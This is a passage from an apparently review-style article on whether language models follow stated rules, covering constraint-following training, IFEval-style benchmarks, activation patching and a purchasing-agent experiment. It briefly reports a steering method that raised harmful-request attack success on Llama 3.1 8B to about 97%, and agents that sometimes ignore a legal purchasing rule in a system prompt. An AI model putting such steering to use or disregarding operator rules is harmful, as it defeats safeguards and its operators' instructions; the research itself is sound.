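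To fix this, the researchers added a reward for general quality. If a response earned any reward for its constraints, it gained an extra point when a separate model rated it highly and lost half a point otherwise. This raised the AlpacaEval score back to 31.6, and the model scored 86.1% on IFEval. But it scored 30% on IFBench, compared with 44.6% without the quality reward and about 25% before training. The run with the quality reward may have been shorter, which could explain some of the difference. If it doesn't, much of the improvement on new constraints had depended on letting the model do the task poorly.

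### Requirements written by experts

A program can check a word limit, but not whether a letter is tactful or a schedule is practical. In *ComplexConstraints and Beyond*, Mehta, Panavas and colleagues (2026) therefore had experts write 1,000 training prompts, mostly about business writing, scheduling and other planning. Each prompt has 10 to 40 criteria for a good response. Some apply only under certain conditions, and others follow from what the user evidently wants.

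Another model, GPT-5-mini, judged which criteria each response met, and the reward was the fraction met. The experts first tested whether the judge applied each criterion correctly. For instance, one criterion required a poem to avoid alliteration, and the judge counted "his heart" as alliteration until the experts defined alliteration more precisely.

The researchers trained Qwen3 4B, a small reasoning model, on about 900 of the prompts. They tested it on the rest and on two benchmarks built by other organizations.

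| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Remaining ComplexConstraints prompts, criteria met | 57.9% | 73.4% |
| AdvancedIF, following a system prompt | 22.5% | 34.9% |
| AdvancedIF, overall | 28.2% | 36.6% |
| MultiChallenge, keeping to earlier instructions | 23.6% | 45.7% |
| MultiChallenge, overall | 41.1% | 51.2% |

On the remaining prompts, the small model did almost as well as a Qwen3 model about 60 times its size that had not received this training. These prompts came from the same experts and process as the training data, so they test new combinations of requirements more than new kinds of requirement.

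The improvement on MultiChallenge is more surprising because every training prompt was a single message, yet the model became almost twice as likely to follow an instruction from earlier in a conversation. Mehta and colleagues suggest that both situations require keeping track of many requirements. If so, training on stated rules can also help a model keep following instructions as a conversation continues.

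However, the result comes from one training run, and the researchers work for Surge AI, a data-labelling company with a commercial interest in expert-written data. They did not train a comparison model on prompts with only a few requirements each, or with a reward for general quality. Almost any kind of reinforcement learning might have made the model reread its prompt more carefully.

Much larger models still often failed to meet every requirement at once. In June 2026, Gemini 3.1 Pro had the best result on the public version of the benchmark, meeting every criterion on 40.4% of prompts. GPT-5.5 did so on 38.7% and Claude Opus 4.8 on 34.9%, and all three developers have since released newer models. A model can score this low even if it follows each individual rule very reliably. If it meets each of 20 independent criteria 95.5% of the time, it will meet all 20 only about 40% of the time.

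Other training runs have produced less improvement on unfamiliar rules. Ren, He and colleagues (2025), in *Instructions are all you need*, trained eight models on 23 types of constraint that a program can check and 25 that call for judgement, such as a rule about style. For the second group, a classifier supplied the rewards. They trained it without human labels on pairs of responses, one written with a constraint in the prompt and one without, and assumed that only the first satisfied the constraint.

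The eight models improved more, on average, on constraints similar to the training data than on different ones. The average gains were 10.1, 5.3 and 4.1 points on three benchmarks with similar constraints, and between 2.5 and 3.6 points on four with different constraints, including agent tasks and long conversations. The benchmarks differ in difficulty, so these figures are only roughly comparable. The largest model was an exception, improving slightly more on the different constraints.

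### Small changes to familiar constraints

*What Makes Good Instruction-Tuning Data?* found that generally better data does not necessarily help a model follow constraints. Training Llama 3.1 8B on a selected tenth of one dataset instead of the whole raised its school mathematics score from 47.5% to 55.2% but lowered its IFEval score from 48.8% to 42.4%. Other selection methods lowered the IFEval score to as little as 34.1%. The paper reports no IFEval score for a random tenth, so the drop may be due to the smaller amount of training rather than what the examples covered.

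A high IFEval score does not guarantee that a model has learned the constraints in a general form. In *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following*, Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2025) wrote nine variants of each IFEval prompt. Three used different words, three added a constraint that did not affect the score, and three changed a number or the task. GPT-5 passed 95.9% of the original prompts, but it passed all ten versions for only 78.4% of prompts. For Qwen3 0.6B, the smallest of the 46 models, the figures were 58.0% and 22.2%.

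The drop is smaller than random failures would cause. A model that failed at random on 4.1% of all prompts would pass all ten versions only 66% of the time, so GPT-5's failures were concentrated in certain groups of prompts. Rewording caused the fewest failures. GPT-5 passed the original and all three reworded versions 90.4% of the time, compared with 86.5% for the versions with an additional constraint.

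In a smaller experiment, Dong and colleagues gave Qwen3 8B the same writing tasks with different word limits, from 50 to 800 in steps of ten. Changing "at most 600 words" to "at most 610 words" could make the model fail on many of the tasks. Any response that satisfies the first limit also satisfies the second, so a model that applied the stated limit would have no reason to do worse after the change.

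When the researchers tuned Qwen2.5 7B on further variants of the IFEval prompts, the share of groups in which it passed all ten versions rose above 45%. Tuning on Alpaca's general instructions made the model slightly worse. The researchers removed only exact copies of the test prompts from the training data, so the gain shows that a model can learn close variants but doesn't show that it can follow new types of rule.

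### Applying a policy supplied at run time

Some models are trained to apply rules that other people will write later. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) describes two models that take a written policy and a piece of content from the developer, then reason about how to classify the content under that policy. For example, a gaming forum could supply a policy on posts about cheating, and a shopping site could supply one on fake reviews. To change the policy, the developer edits the text instead of training a new classifier.

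The models follow an approach that OpenAI first used in an internal tool. Reinforcement learning rewarded the tool for matching human experts' verdicts, which taught it to work out how a policy leads to a judgement. OpenAI says reasoning helps the new models generalize to newly written policies.

In the main test, each model received several policies at once and had to classify a text correctly under all of them. According to OpenAI's *Technical Report* (2025), the larger model succeeded 46.3% of the time and the smaller one 43.6%. The gpt-oss models they were built from scored 32.5% and 32.1%. GPT-5 with reasoning, a much more capable model in general, scored 43.2%. Training on policies clearly helped, but OpenAI does not say whether it had trained the models on the policies in this test.

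The public ToxicChat benchmark may be closer to a test with a new policy, since OpenAI wrote a short prompt for it by adapting some of its internal policies. On a combined measure of missed cases and false alarms, the larger model scored 79.3%, compared with 76.7% for its parent, and the smaller model scored 79.9%, compared with 75.9% for its parent. OpenAI warns that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of labelled examples can still do better than either model does with a written policy.

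Learning to apply rules to other people's text did not make these models better at following rules about their own text. OpenAI tested whether users could trick a model into writing a phrase that the system prompt prohibited. The larger model resisted 80.7% of the time, compared with 91.2% for the model it was trained from, and the smaller one resisted 64.2% of the time, compared with 79.3%. OpenAI does not intend the models for conversation and does not know why they did worse. But if the training had taught a general habit of obeying written rules, that habit should have carried over to the models' own writing.

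### A habit of checking or a larger stock of rules

Dong and colleagues' other experiments suggest that models often fail to notice when their own responses break a stated rule, which they should be able to do if training had taught them a general habit of checking. Small models did much better when the researchers took several responses to each prompt and used a program to find one that complied. With three attempts per prompt, Qwen3 4B outperformed a single attempt by Llama 3.3 70B, the best open model in their comparison. The small model could already write compliant responses, but did not do so reliably on the first attempt.

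More reasoning, which gives a model a chance to check its work, also usually helped, especially for GPT-5-mini, but it made Qwen3 32B less reliable. When two other Qwen models rated their own chances of following a prompt, their ratings predicted success hardly better than guessing.

Models improved on IFBench, and the small networks could apply new rewriting rules. The view that training adds one rule at a time to a fixed stock cannot explain either result. A more plausible version is that models learn reusable skills, such as counting words or placing a keyword, and combine them to satisfy new constraints. This would explain why the range of training values matters and why models improve less on unfamiliar kinds of rule. It explains the improvement on MultiChallenge less well, unless keeping track of many requirements is also one of these skills.

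Such a skill would be almost the same as the disposition the other view describes. To tell the two apart, researchers would need new rules that the model already has the skills to follow. They could first use worked examples to confirm that a model can end its sentences with the names of rivers, then train it on unrelated constraints, such as word limits and required keywords. If the model then obeyed the river rule more often than before when the prompt stated the rule without examples, better counting could not explain the improvement.

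## How a model carries out a rule given in the prompt

A network's internal activity may help show whether a model that breaks a rule was unable to apply it or did not treat it as binding. In one experiment on a rule stated in the prompt, models first worked out whether the rule's condition held and settled on an answer only in later layers. Other studies compared networks before and after instruction tuning and found the largest changes in the last layers. None of these studies compared how a base model and its tuned version process the same stated rule, so any account of what tuning adds to that process is partly guesswork.

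### Activation patching

A model's layers pass along lists of numbers called activations, with one list for each token. Each layer computes new values from these lists and adds them to the existing ones. Some of the new values come from attention, which brings information from earlier tokens to the current one. The list at the final token determines the model's prediction.

A researcher may be able to read a fact from the activations, such as whether a number in the prompt is even, although the model never uses that fact. Activation patching tests what the model does use:

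1. Run the model on a prompt and note its answer.
2. Run it on a second prompt, called the donor, and save the activations.
3. Run the original prompt again, but at one layer and one token, replace the activations with the donor's.
4. Check whether the answer changes.

Everything else in the patched run comes from the original prompt, and later layers can still attend to it. If the answer changes, the replaced activations contained information that affected the answer. Repeating the procedure at every layer shows where in the network that information is.

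### Testing the condition and choosing the answer

In *Test, then Route*, Thavarasa and Sukumar (2026) applied this method to the rule "if the number is greater than 5, output dog, otherwise output cat". To follow this rule, a model has to test the condition and then choose the matching word. They call the second step routing.

Changing 7 to 3 in the donor changes both the result of the test and the correct word, so a successful patch could have carried either. To distinguish the two, the researchers also swapped the words in the rule, which gave them four prompts.

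| Prompt | Word for numbers above 5 | Example number | Above 5? | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | dog | 7 | yes | dog |
| New number | dog | 3 | no | cat |
| Swapped rule | cat | 7 | yes | cat |
| New number and swapped rule | cat | 3 | no | dog |

Suppose a layer carries only the result of the test. A patch from the swapped-rule prompt then brings in a "yes", which the original run already had, so the answer stays "dog". A patch from the prompt with both changes brings in a "no". Later layers apply the original rule to that "no" and produce "cat", even though the original prompt and the prompt with both changes each lead to "dog" on their own. If the layer instead carries the chosen word, only the patch from the swapped-rule prompt changes the answer.

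Both patterns appeared in Gemma 3 4B, a Google model with 34 layers. At layers 20 to 22, patches from the swapped-rule prompt never changed the answer, while patches from the prompt with both changes did so at least 97% of the time. At layer 23, patches from the swapped-rule prompt changed the answer 99% of the time, and patches from the prompt with both changes did so 0% of the time. The model evidently evaluated the condition before it selected a word.

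The researchers made all these patches at the last token of the prompt. When they instead patched the number itself, the effect was strongest at layers 14 and 15 and had disappeared by layer 20. The model therefore seems to test the number where it appears in the text and then move the result to the last token, where it produces its answer.

The researchers repeated the experiment with Gemma 3 12B and Qwen3 8B, and with the rule in English, Chinese, Hindi, Indonesian, Tamil and Sinhala. In 17 of the 18 combinations of model and language, they found a middle layer that met their standard for carrying the test result separately from the answer. The exception, Qwen in Tamil, narrowly missed the cut-off at the layer their procedure selected but passed at another.

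In Gemma 3 4B, the middle layers also carried the result for other conditions, such as whether a letter was a vowel or a number was in the set {2, 3, 5, 7}. The pattern was the same when the answers were "block" and "allow". This suggests the network has a fairly general way to represent whether a stated condition holds.

### The search for a reusable way to choose the answer

Thavarasa and Sukumar also looked for a general component that selects the answer. At the layer where the chosen word first appears, they trained a small adjustment to the activations to make the model switch between "dog" and "cat". In all three models, it worked on every test item with those words, but at most 1.3% of the time when the answers were "fox" and "owl".

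In Gemma 3 4B, the adjustment depended on the answer words and not on the language of the rule. It worked when the rule was in Tamil or Chinese, as long as the answers were still "dog" and "cat". If it had meant "use the word for when the condition holds", it should have worked with any pair of answers. Training an adjustment on two pairs at once did not make it work with "fox" and "owl" either.

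These results do not rule out a general mechanism. The models could follow the rule with "fox" and "owl", so they have some way of handling new pairs. Attention may copy whichever word the rule specifies. This copying could be general even if the activations that arrive at the last token are specific to the word.

A comparison in Gemma 3 4B gives this idea some support. Thavarasa and Sukumar identified ten attention heads (components that each carry out one pattern of attention) that help the model complete "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Three of the ten also helped it choose between "dog" and "cat", and none was in the layers that carried the result of the test. They call this comparison suggestive because each head had only a weak effect.

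### Eight examples and an unspecified kind of model

Every prompt in the experiment contained the rule and eight worked examples, such as the number 6 followed by "dog". The sample prompts use single digits, so eight examples could show the correct answer for most of the possible numbers. A model might have inferred the rule from these examples without using the sentence that stated it. *Contextualize-then-Aggregate* (Bakalova, Veitsman and colleagues, 2025) traced how Gemma 2 2B does something similar on five tasks. The model interprets individual examples in context and then combines what they have in common.

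Thavarasa and Sukumar did not test the models without the examples, which would show whether the models can use the sentence alone. They also did not test examples that contradict the rule, which would show whether the models rely on the sentence or the examples. They do not say whether they used the base or tuned versions of their models, and the developers publish both. The prompts were lists of numbers and outputs, a pattern that base models continue well, so the experiment might have worked with either version.

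The study also covers only successful rule following. The researchers analysed a model in a given language only if the model was right at least 85% of the time in that language, and they dropped any item for which it got any of the four prompts wrong. Their results show how a model applies a rule, but not what makes it apply one.

### Attention to instructions before and after tuning

*From Language Modeling to Instruction Following* (Wu et al., 2023) compared pretrained models with their tuned versions, partly by estimating how much each prompt word influenced the response. The tuned models were better at recognizing which part of a prompt was the instruction, and the instruction kept influencing the response as they wrote. Their attention heads also captured more relationships between instruction verbs and other words. In the feed-forward layers, which process each token separately, tuning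 shifted existing knowledge toward the tasks users ask for.

The river rule has to keep influencing the response, because the model must apply it at the end of every sentence. But the words in a rule can influence a response even when the model doesn't obey the rule. If the model wrote an essay about rivers instead of following the rule, the prompt would still have strongly influenced the response.

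A more direct comparison suggests that sensitivity to instructions starts in pretraining and that tuning extends it into deeper layers, closer to the output. *Roles of Scaling and Instruction Tuning in Language Perception* (2023) measured how attention within a sentence changed when an instruction came before it. The instruction clearly changed attention in the early layers of LLaMA, a base model, and of Alpaca and Vicuna, two models tuned from it. In deeper layers, the effect weakened in LLaMA but grew stronger in the tuned models. Meaningless text in place of the instruction did not produce this difference.

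Two other studies also suggest that tuning changes how a model uses the abilities it already has. In *Analyzing the Rapid Generalization of SFT*, Zhao, Du and colleagues found that models selectively activate the attention heads relevant to a task during fine-tuning. *Automatic or Controlled?* (2026) compares how base and tuned models process repeated information, and concludes that tuning shifts the default from automatic to controlled processing. Neither result concerns invented rules, but following such a rule, like controlled processing, means overriding the most natural continuation.

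### Which layers tuning changes

Zhao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning*, compared base and instruction-tuned versions of Mistral 7B and of OLMo 2 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. They chose these families because the tuned versions had received no reinforcement learning or preference training. In the largest OLMo 2, the two versions' activations had nearly the same structure through most of the network. Their similarity score, where 1 means identical structure, stayed above 0.98 until layer 56 and then fell to about 0.94 at the end. When they fine-tuned models themselves, the weights also changed most in the last layers.

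Together with *Test, then Route*, this suggests a simple account in which pretraining builds the middle layers that test a rule's condition, and tuning mostly changes how the last layers turn the result into an answer. The superficial alignment hypothesis would predict something similar, and the partial success of Hewitt and colleagues' hand-written adapter would also fit.

However, a small change in the middle layers could affect how a model treats a stated rule without lowering the similarity score much, because the score summarizes activations over many texts. For example, the 13 numbers that Morris and colleagues trained had a large effect on a model's mathematics score.

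The layers that change most are not necessarily the best to train. Zhao, Gong and colleagues trained OLMo 2 7B with LoRA adapters in only one middle segment, and the model scored 37.5% on school mathematics problems, compared with 28% with adapters spread over all layers. With the 1-billion-parameter model, training only the last fifth of the layers gave 13.5%, compared with 19% for all layers.

The researchers tried to measure each part's contribution by swapping blocks of layers between the base and tuned models. The effects were tiny. For OLMo 2 13B on MMLU, the reported changes were no larger than 0.003 on a scale from 0 to 1. The tests covered knowledge, mathematics, coding and conversation but did not include IFEval, so they don't show which layers a model needs to obey a constraint.

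### A direction linked to compliance

If tuning gave models a general tendency to obey stated rules, researchers might be able to find it in the activations and strengthen it. In *Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression*, Han, Lim and colleagues (2026) found a candidate for this tendency while studying how models express ten human values, such as tradition and achievement.

For each value, they subtracted a model's average activations when it did not express the value from its average activations when it did. They did this once without a system prompt and once with one that told the model to hold the value. The difference between the two results is roughly what the system prompt contributes. These differences pointed in similar directions for all ten values, with an average similarity of 0.48, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means the same direction. The differences therefore seem to share a component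 that has more to do with following the prompt than with any particular value.

The researchers then added the average difference to the activations of Llama 3.1 8B while a system prompt encouraged it to comply with harmful requests. The success rate of these attacks rose from 13.3% to 97.2% on one set of requests and from 23.8% to 90.4% on another. They report that the effect extends to base models. If so, pretraining may already create something like a compliance direction, and tuning might only have to make more use of it.

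The same adjustment also made models better at following instructions about grammatical gender in translations, but it barely helped with structural constraints of the kind IFEval tests, such as strict JSON formatting. Han and colleagues suggest that the models lacked the ability to satisfy those constraints, and that the adjustment can only bring out abilities they already have.

That explanation is incomplete, because Dong and colleagues found that small models can often satisfy a constraint given several attempts, so a stronger tendency to comply should have raised their scores at least somewhat. The direction may control something narrower than general obedience. Han and colleagues suggest that it may work partly by weakening refusals, which would increase compliance with harmful requests but not with requests for JSON.

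### Arbitrary rules about code words

Delaunay (2026), in *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?*, tested whether models follow rules that no ordinary task would suggest. The models read a note about a patient with a minor complaint and judged how urgent the case was. The instructions contained an overriding rule, such as to classify the case as immediate if the note mentions the code word "saffron", whatever the symptoms. One note described a minor sunburn "without tagged saffron blistering".

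Most of the models were decision models, which give a probability for each permitted answer in a single step and write no text. Delaunay also tested an ordinary language model, Qwen3.5 4B, in the same way. Each pair of figures in the table gives the percentage of cases in which the model followed the rule, first when choosing among three levels of urgency and then when answering a yes-or-no question.

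| Model | Parameters | One code word | Either of two | Both of two | Lookalike word | All cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laya | 0.4 billion | 0 / 6 | 0 / 4 | 0 / 6 | 0 / 8 | 0 / 7 |
| Tev1 | 0.8 billion | 0 / 30 | 62 / 100 | 14 / 34 | 0 / 34 | 23 / 55 |
| d1 | 3 billion | 98 / 98 | 100 / 100 | 90 / 98 | 74 / 72 | 94 / 95 |
| Tev1 | 4 billion | 98 / 100 | 100 / 100 | 48 / 100 | 80 / 76 | 88 / 96 |
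| Qwen3.5 | 4 billion | 98 / 98 | 100 / 100 | 34 / 96 | 74 / 74 | 84 / 95 |
| Clef | 27 billion | 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 | 78 / 76 | 96 / 96 |

Decision models with at least 3 billion parameters followed the rules in 85% to 96% of cases, while the two smaller ones mostly failed. Laya, one of the smaller models, had the highest accuracy on a natural language inference test, so its skill at a familiar task did not carry over to invented rules. The gap between the larger and smaller models may not be due to size alone, because Laya also has a different design. Qwen3 0.6B, whose size is between those of Laya and the smaller Tev1, passed 58% of the original IFEval prompts in the study by Dong and colleagues.

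When they had to choose among three levels, three of the larger models often failed to apply a rule that required both code words, but they almost always applied it when the question was yes or no. They could evidently recognize that both words were present. They may therefore have had trouble using that result to choose a level, which would be consistent with the separate stages in *Test, then Route*. However, a different question could also change how a model reads the note.

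Even the largest model made mistakes on lookalike words. Models usually handled near-synonyms and other decoys correctly, but they were right in only 28% to 31% of cases with a longer word that contained the code word, such as "velvetwood" when the code word was "velvet". They probably mistook part of the longer word for the code word. The rule applied if the note mentioned the word "anywhere", so whether these answers were wrong depends partly on what counts as a mention.

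Delaunay also checked whether models that followed a rule did so for the right reason, by deleting words from the notes and measuring how the probabilities changed. If a rule requires both code words, each word should matter only when the other is present. If either word is enough, deleting one of the two should make little difference. The effects matched the rule's logic in 83% to 100% of these checks, so the models were not simply reacting to a strange word in a medical note.

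### Following a procedure for many steps

A model may apply a rule correctly once but fail when it has to apply it many times. Barman, Naim and Asher (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization*, prompted models with an explicit procedure for adding two numbers and told them to write out every step before giving the sum. The model adds the last digits and any carried digit, writes down the result and repeats the procedure on the remaining digits. For 47 + 38, it adds 7 and 8, writes 5 and carries 1, then adds 4, 3 and 1 to get 85.

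Accuracy fell as the numbers got longer, although the procedure was the same for any length. Between 5 and 35 digits, the share of correct sums dropped from 90% to 39% for Qwen3 32B and from 82% to 0% for Llama 3.1 70B. Smaller models were below 5% by 25 digits. These models date from 2024 and 2025, so the lengths at which they failed are weak evidence about current ones.

Small errors at each step could explain most of Qwen's decline. If a model gets five steps right 90% of the time and its error rate per step stays constant, it should get 35 steps right about 48% of the time (0.9 to the seventh power). The same calculation gives 25% for Llama. Llama scored zero, so its errors must have become more frequent as the numbers grew.

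Correct sums were also poor evidence that a model had followed the procedure. At five digits, Qwen gave 90 correct sums out of 100, but only 24 of them came with a correct list of steps. It had presumably learned other ways to add during pretraining, and these could give the right answer even when it made mistakes in the required steps.

Barman and colleagues relate this to an argument by the philosopher Saul Kripke. Suppose someone has only added numbers below 57. Their answers fit both addition and an operation called "quus", which gives the ordinary sum when both numbers are below 57 and gives 5 otherwise. It is impossible to tell from these answers alone which rule the person was following. The researchers conclude that success on a fixed set of test cases is not enough to show that a model has learned a rule. They argue that tests should also extend the rule to larger cases and examine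 how the model applies it.

Another of their experiments separates knowing a rule from carrying it out. Qwen3 32B wrote the correct general formula for 191 of 214 word problems. When it applied those formulas to new problems with ordinary numbers, it got 181 of the 191 right. With the same formulas and much larger numbers, it got only 90 right.

### Inability and disposition

Many of these failures are not evidence that a model lacks a disposition to follow rules. A model that writes out twenty steps of the required procedure and then drops a carried digit was following the procedure but made a mistake. Qwen's correct sums are harder to interpret. If it made mistakes in the steps and then added the numbers in its usual way, its correct answers hid the fact that it did not rely on the stated procedure. Laya's near-zero score is also ambiguous, because Delaunay did not test whether Laya would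 apply the rules when given worked examples.

Activation patching could help separate these cases. When a model breaks a conditional rule, researchers could check whether its middle layers carry the correct result of the test. If they do, the model evaluated the condition but did not act on it; otherwise, the failure happened earlier. Thavarasa and Sukumar suggest that a monitor could read this result before the model produces its answer.

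Researchers could also use the same method to test the two views of tuning more directly, by giving a base model and its tuned version a stated rule with no worked examples. If the base model's middle layers already evaluated the rule's condition but the result didn't affect its output, tuning would mainly have to connect that result to the answer. If the evaluation appeared only after tuning, tuning would determine whether the model starts to apply the rule at all, in addition to changing the output.

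## Rules that conflict with a model's habits or other instructions

If a model would behave the same way without a rule, its compliance doesn't show whether it treats rules as binding. For example, a model asked to explain bread in full sentences would have used full sentences anyway. Models with strong and weak tendencies to obey will look the same until a habit or another instruction favours breaking the rule.

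The disposition view predicts that a stated rule will still have some effect even when it conflicts with the style of the tuning examples. The best tests use rules that are easy to follow, because a model that breaks a difficult rule may simply have made a mistake in carrying it out.

### Rules against the conventions of tuning data

Annotators who write tuning examples mostly follow the same conventions, such as correct spelling and advice in bulleted lists. In *Inverse IFEval*, Zhang, Lei and colleagues (2025) collected these conventions and wrote instructions that go against them. Their benchmark has 1,012 questions, half in English and half in Chinese, in eight categories.

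| Category | Convention | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Intentional textual flaws | Text has no errors | Explain traffic lights in three sentences with one, two and three typos |
| Unconventional formatting | Advice comes in lists or paragraphs | Give ten fitness tips with no list and no paragraph breaks |
| Code without comments | Code has comments and clear names | Write a database command with no comments |
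| Deliberately incorrect answers | Answers are correct | Answer ten easy questions but get only five right |
| Counterfactual answering | Reference texts are true | Name the author of a Sherlock Holmes novel from a passage that credits H. G. Wells |
| Mid-turn changes | Instructions stay the same | Ignore several questions about gemstones and say how many sides a triangle has |
| Question correction | Questions have no errors | Solve a sum whose four answer options are all wrong |
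| Instructional induction | Familiar problems have a standard solution | Say how far two people ran on a 400-metre path, given their speeds |

The last two categories test whether a model notices a trap more than whether it follows rules, so the overall score combines the two abilities. In question correction, for example, a model fails if it picks one of the options, which is arguably what it was told to do.

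The researchers tested 22 models from 2025, and language models judged the responses. These are some of the English scores, in percent.

| Model | Overall | Typos | Formatting | No comments | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3, high reasoning (OpenAI) | 76 | 88 | 68 | 83 | 79 |
| Claude 4 Opus, reasoning (Anthropic) | 67 | 84 | 47 | 80 | 90 |
| GPT-OSS-120B (OpenAI) | 65 | 68 | 72 | 85 | 33 |
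| Qwen3 30B, reasoning (Alibaba) | 49 | 47 | 31 | 76 | 57 |
| Qwen3 30B, no reasoning (Alibaba) | 30 | 14 | 16 | 76 | 14 |

OpenAI's o3 had the highest overall score, and a Qwen model without reasoning had the lowest. A larger Qwen model, also without reasoning, ranked fifth on IFEval but fifteenth on this benchmark, so a model's success with ordinary constraints did not predict how well it followed constraints that conflict with its habits.

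GPT-OSS scored 24 points higher than Claude on formatting but 58 points lower on giving deliberately wrong answers. If each model had a single tendency to obey, the more obedient model should have done better in both categories. Inability is a poor explanation for the low scores on wrong answers, since a model that knows the capital of Japan can easily name another city. When the researchers asked Doubao, a ByteDance model, to get only one of five easy questions right, it answered all five correctly.

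Some other failures do look like mistakes in execution. For the question about traffic lights, Claude put no typos in its first two sentences and four in the third. The typos were clearly a response to the instruction, but they were in the wrong places.

When the researchers took the best of 32 responses to each prompt, four of the five models they tried scored close to 90% or above. They conclude that the models can do the tasks. These scores may be too high because the judges agreed with human experts only 98% of the time. If a judge wrongly passed 2% of failed responses, a model that always failed would still get at least one pass in 32 responses on about 48% of prompts.

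Zhang, Lei and colleagues attribute the failures to habits learned in tuning, but they did not test base models. Correct spelling and true answers are also common in pretraining text, so some of these habits may have formed before tuning.

### Rules against common knowledge

A stated rule can also contradict what a model has learned about the world. In *Absurd World*, Albright, Muktadir and colleagues (2026) described a football shootout in which two teams take five shots each, and asked 14 models who won. In some versions, a team scored by missing the net, or the team with the lowest score won, but the arithmetic was as easy as in the ordinary game.

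Most models had little trouble following the rules. Two reasoning models, DeepSeek R1 and a version of Nvidia's Nemotron, answered correctly every time under every set of rules when the prompt had no worked examples. Across all 14 models, average accuracy was 96.4% with ordinary scoring, 95.2% when the lowest score won and 90.7% when misses earned points.

The weakest model, Google's Gemma 2 27B, fell from 81% with ordinary scoring to 48% when misses earned points. It still got 78% when the lowest score won, a rule that also reverses the usual winner. The drop apparently came from trouble counting misses as points, not from a tendency to name the usual winner.

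Worked examples made the problem worse. With three examples in the prompt, Gemma scored 37% on the ordinary game and 7% when misses earned points. About a quarter of these games should be draws under either rule, so a model that ignored the change would have scored about 25%. Albright and colleagues caution that the errors do not establish a bias towards real-world rules.

Xu, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Code over Words*, found clearer signs of such a bias using Baba Is You, a puzzle game whose rules can be as strange as "Lava is Safe". They measured how much more probability a model gave to a continuation that fitted the stated rule than to one that fitted common sense. When the rules were in plain English, the difference was −0.18 for Llama 3 70B, so the model favoured common sense, and more strongly than the 8-billion-parameter version did.

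When the researchers wrote the same rules as code, the larger model's difference rose to +0.29, so the model could use the rules, at least in that form. Xu and colleagues think the word "lava" evokes danger in ordinary prose, and that this association matters less in code. Code may also make a rule's consequences more explicit. The test used 45 scenarios and a model from 2024, and the stronger models in *Absurd World* handled altered rules in English without difficulty.

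### Flipped labels

In flipped-label experiments, the prompt contains worked examples with reversed labels. For instance, every positive film review is labelled "negative" and every negative one "positive". The model then has to label a new review. The prompt usually doesn't state the rule, so the model has to infer it from the examples and use familiar words to mean their opposites.

*Larger language models do in-context learning differently* (2023) compares Google's PaLM with Flan-PaLM, the same model after instruction tuning. The examples in the prompt had flipped labels, but the researchers marked answers against the ordinary labels, so a model that followed the examples would score below 50%. PaLM's accuracy fell as low as 31%, so it gave the flipped label about 69% of the time. Flan-PaLM did not fall below 50% at any size.

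Tuning had not made the model worse at learning from examples in general. When the labels were "foo" and "bar", the smallest Flan-PaLM did 9.6% better than the PaLM model of the same size. The researchers conclude that tuning strengthened the use of examples, but strengthened reliance on the ordinary meanings of words even more.

This is only indirect evidence against the disposition view, because that view concerns rules stated in the prompt. When Li and colleagues told GPT-4 outright that the labels were swapped, it did only moderately worse on average than with ordinary labels. Flan-PaLM's tuning data also used labels in their ordinary sense, so the model had been trained to read them that way.

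*Symbol tuning improves in-context learning in language models* (2023) describes tuning models on examples with arbitrary symbols as labels, so that the models had to learn the labels' meaning from the prompt. These models followed flipped labels much better than instruction-tuned models of every size, although their training had included no flipped labels. How a model learns to follow its prompt thus depends on which information it needs to complete the tuning examples.

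Later results are mixed. Gao and Gao (2026), in *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*, studied Qwen3 4B before and after post-training. They measured its preference between two labels as the natural logarithm of the ratio of the labels' probabilities, and divided this into a part that follows the examples (R) and a part that follows the words' meanings (P). The preference is R + P with ordinary labels and R − P with flipped labels, because flipping makes the two parts oppose each other.

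Post-training raised R from 2.87 to 7.30 and P from 2.52 to 6.75. Unlike with Flan-PaLM, tuning strengthened both influences by about the same factor. With flipped labels, the preference for the label that the examples called for therefore rose from 0.35 to 0.55. The odds in favour of that label went from about 1.4:1 to about 1.7:1, so the tuned model still only slightly favoured the examples.

Krishna Kumar (2025) reports in *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning* that the tuned Llama 3.1 8B gave the flipped label 51.6% of the time on one set of film reviews and 52.6% on another. But the prompt also included an instruction to classify the sentiment of the review, which the flipped examples contradicted. A model that treated the instruction as binding could reasonably treat the examples as mistakes. The result is therefore better evidence of how the model responds to a conflict between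 an instruction and examples than of a failure to follow a rule.

Adding more examples to the prompt does not always get a model to follow a rule that conflicts with its habits. *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning* (Kossen et al., 2023) found that models did better than chance on flipped labels but stopped improving as examples were added, and remained less certain than with ordinary labels. *Fine-Tuned In-Context Learners for Efficient Adaptation* (2025) reports that examples alone worked badly on a reasoning task with "yes" and "no" swapped, while fine-tuning worked much better.

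### A purchasing rule that nearly doubles the price

In *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?*, Okamoto, Erol and Erol (2026) gave twelve tuned models a rule that was easy to follow and a strong reason to break it. Each model played "Penny", a purchasing assistant in a company's chat system. The system prompt told Penny to pay attention to cost and delivery times, and it included a note from the legal department about an environmental regulation.

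An employee then asked for toner cartridges, and the model had to recommend one of five vendors. Three had no environmental certification, charged between $2,800 and $3,100, and delivered good products within three days. The two certified vendors charged $5,200 and $5,800, took at least a week to deliver, and sold lower-quality products. The researchers counted a response as compliant if it recommended a certified vendor.

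They worded the regulation in three ways:

- As a command, it "now requires" certified vendors for purchases over $1,000.
- As information, the state "has enacted an environmental regulation" that covers such purchases.
- With discretion, the rule is "not mandatory", although uncertified vendors may cost the company extra.

Each wording appeared in four versions: with no fine, a small fine with an unlikely audit, a medium fine with a possible audit, and a large fine with a likely audit. Each model answered 25 times under each of the 12 combinations.

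When the regulation was a command and the prompt mentioned no fine, ten models chose a certified vendor every time. Mistral Small did so 96% of the time and GLM 4.7 Flash 83%. A single sentence in the system prompt was usually enough to make a model recommend a worse product at nearly twice the price.

Compliance over all 12 combinations ranged from 43.5% to 89.5% across models. These figures exaggerate how often models broke a rule, because a third of the combinations explicitly allowed any vendor. The informational wording is also a weak test because it mentions a regulation without explaining what it requires, so a model has to guess that the certification column in the vendor list is relevant.

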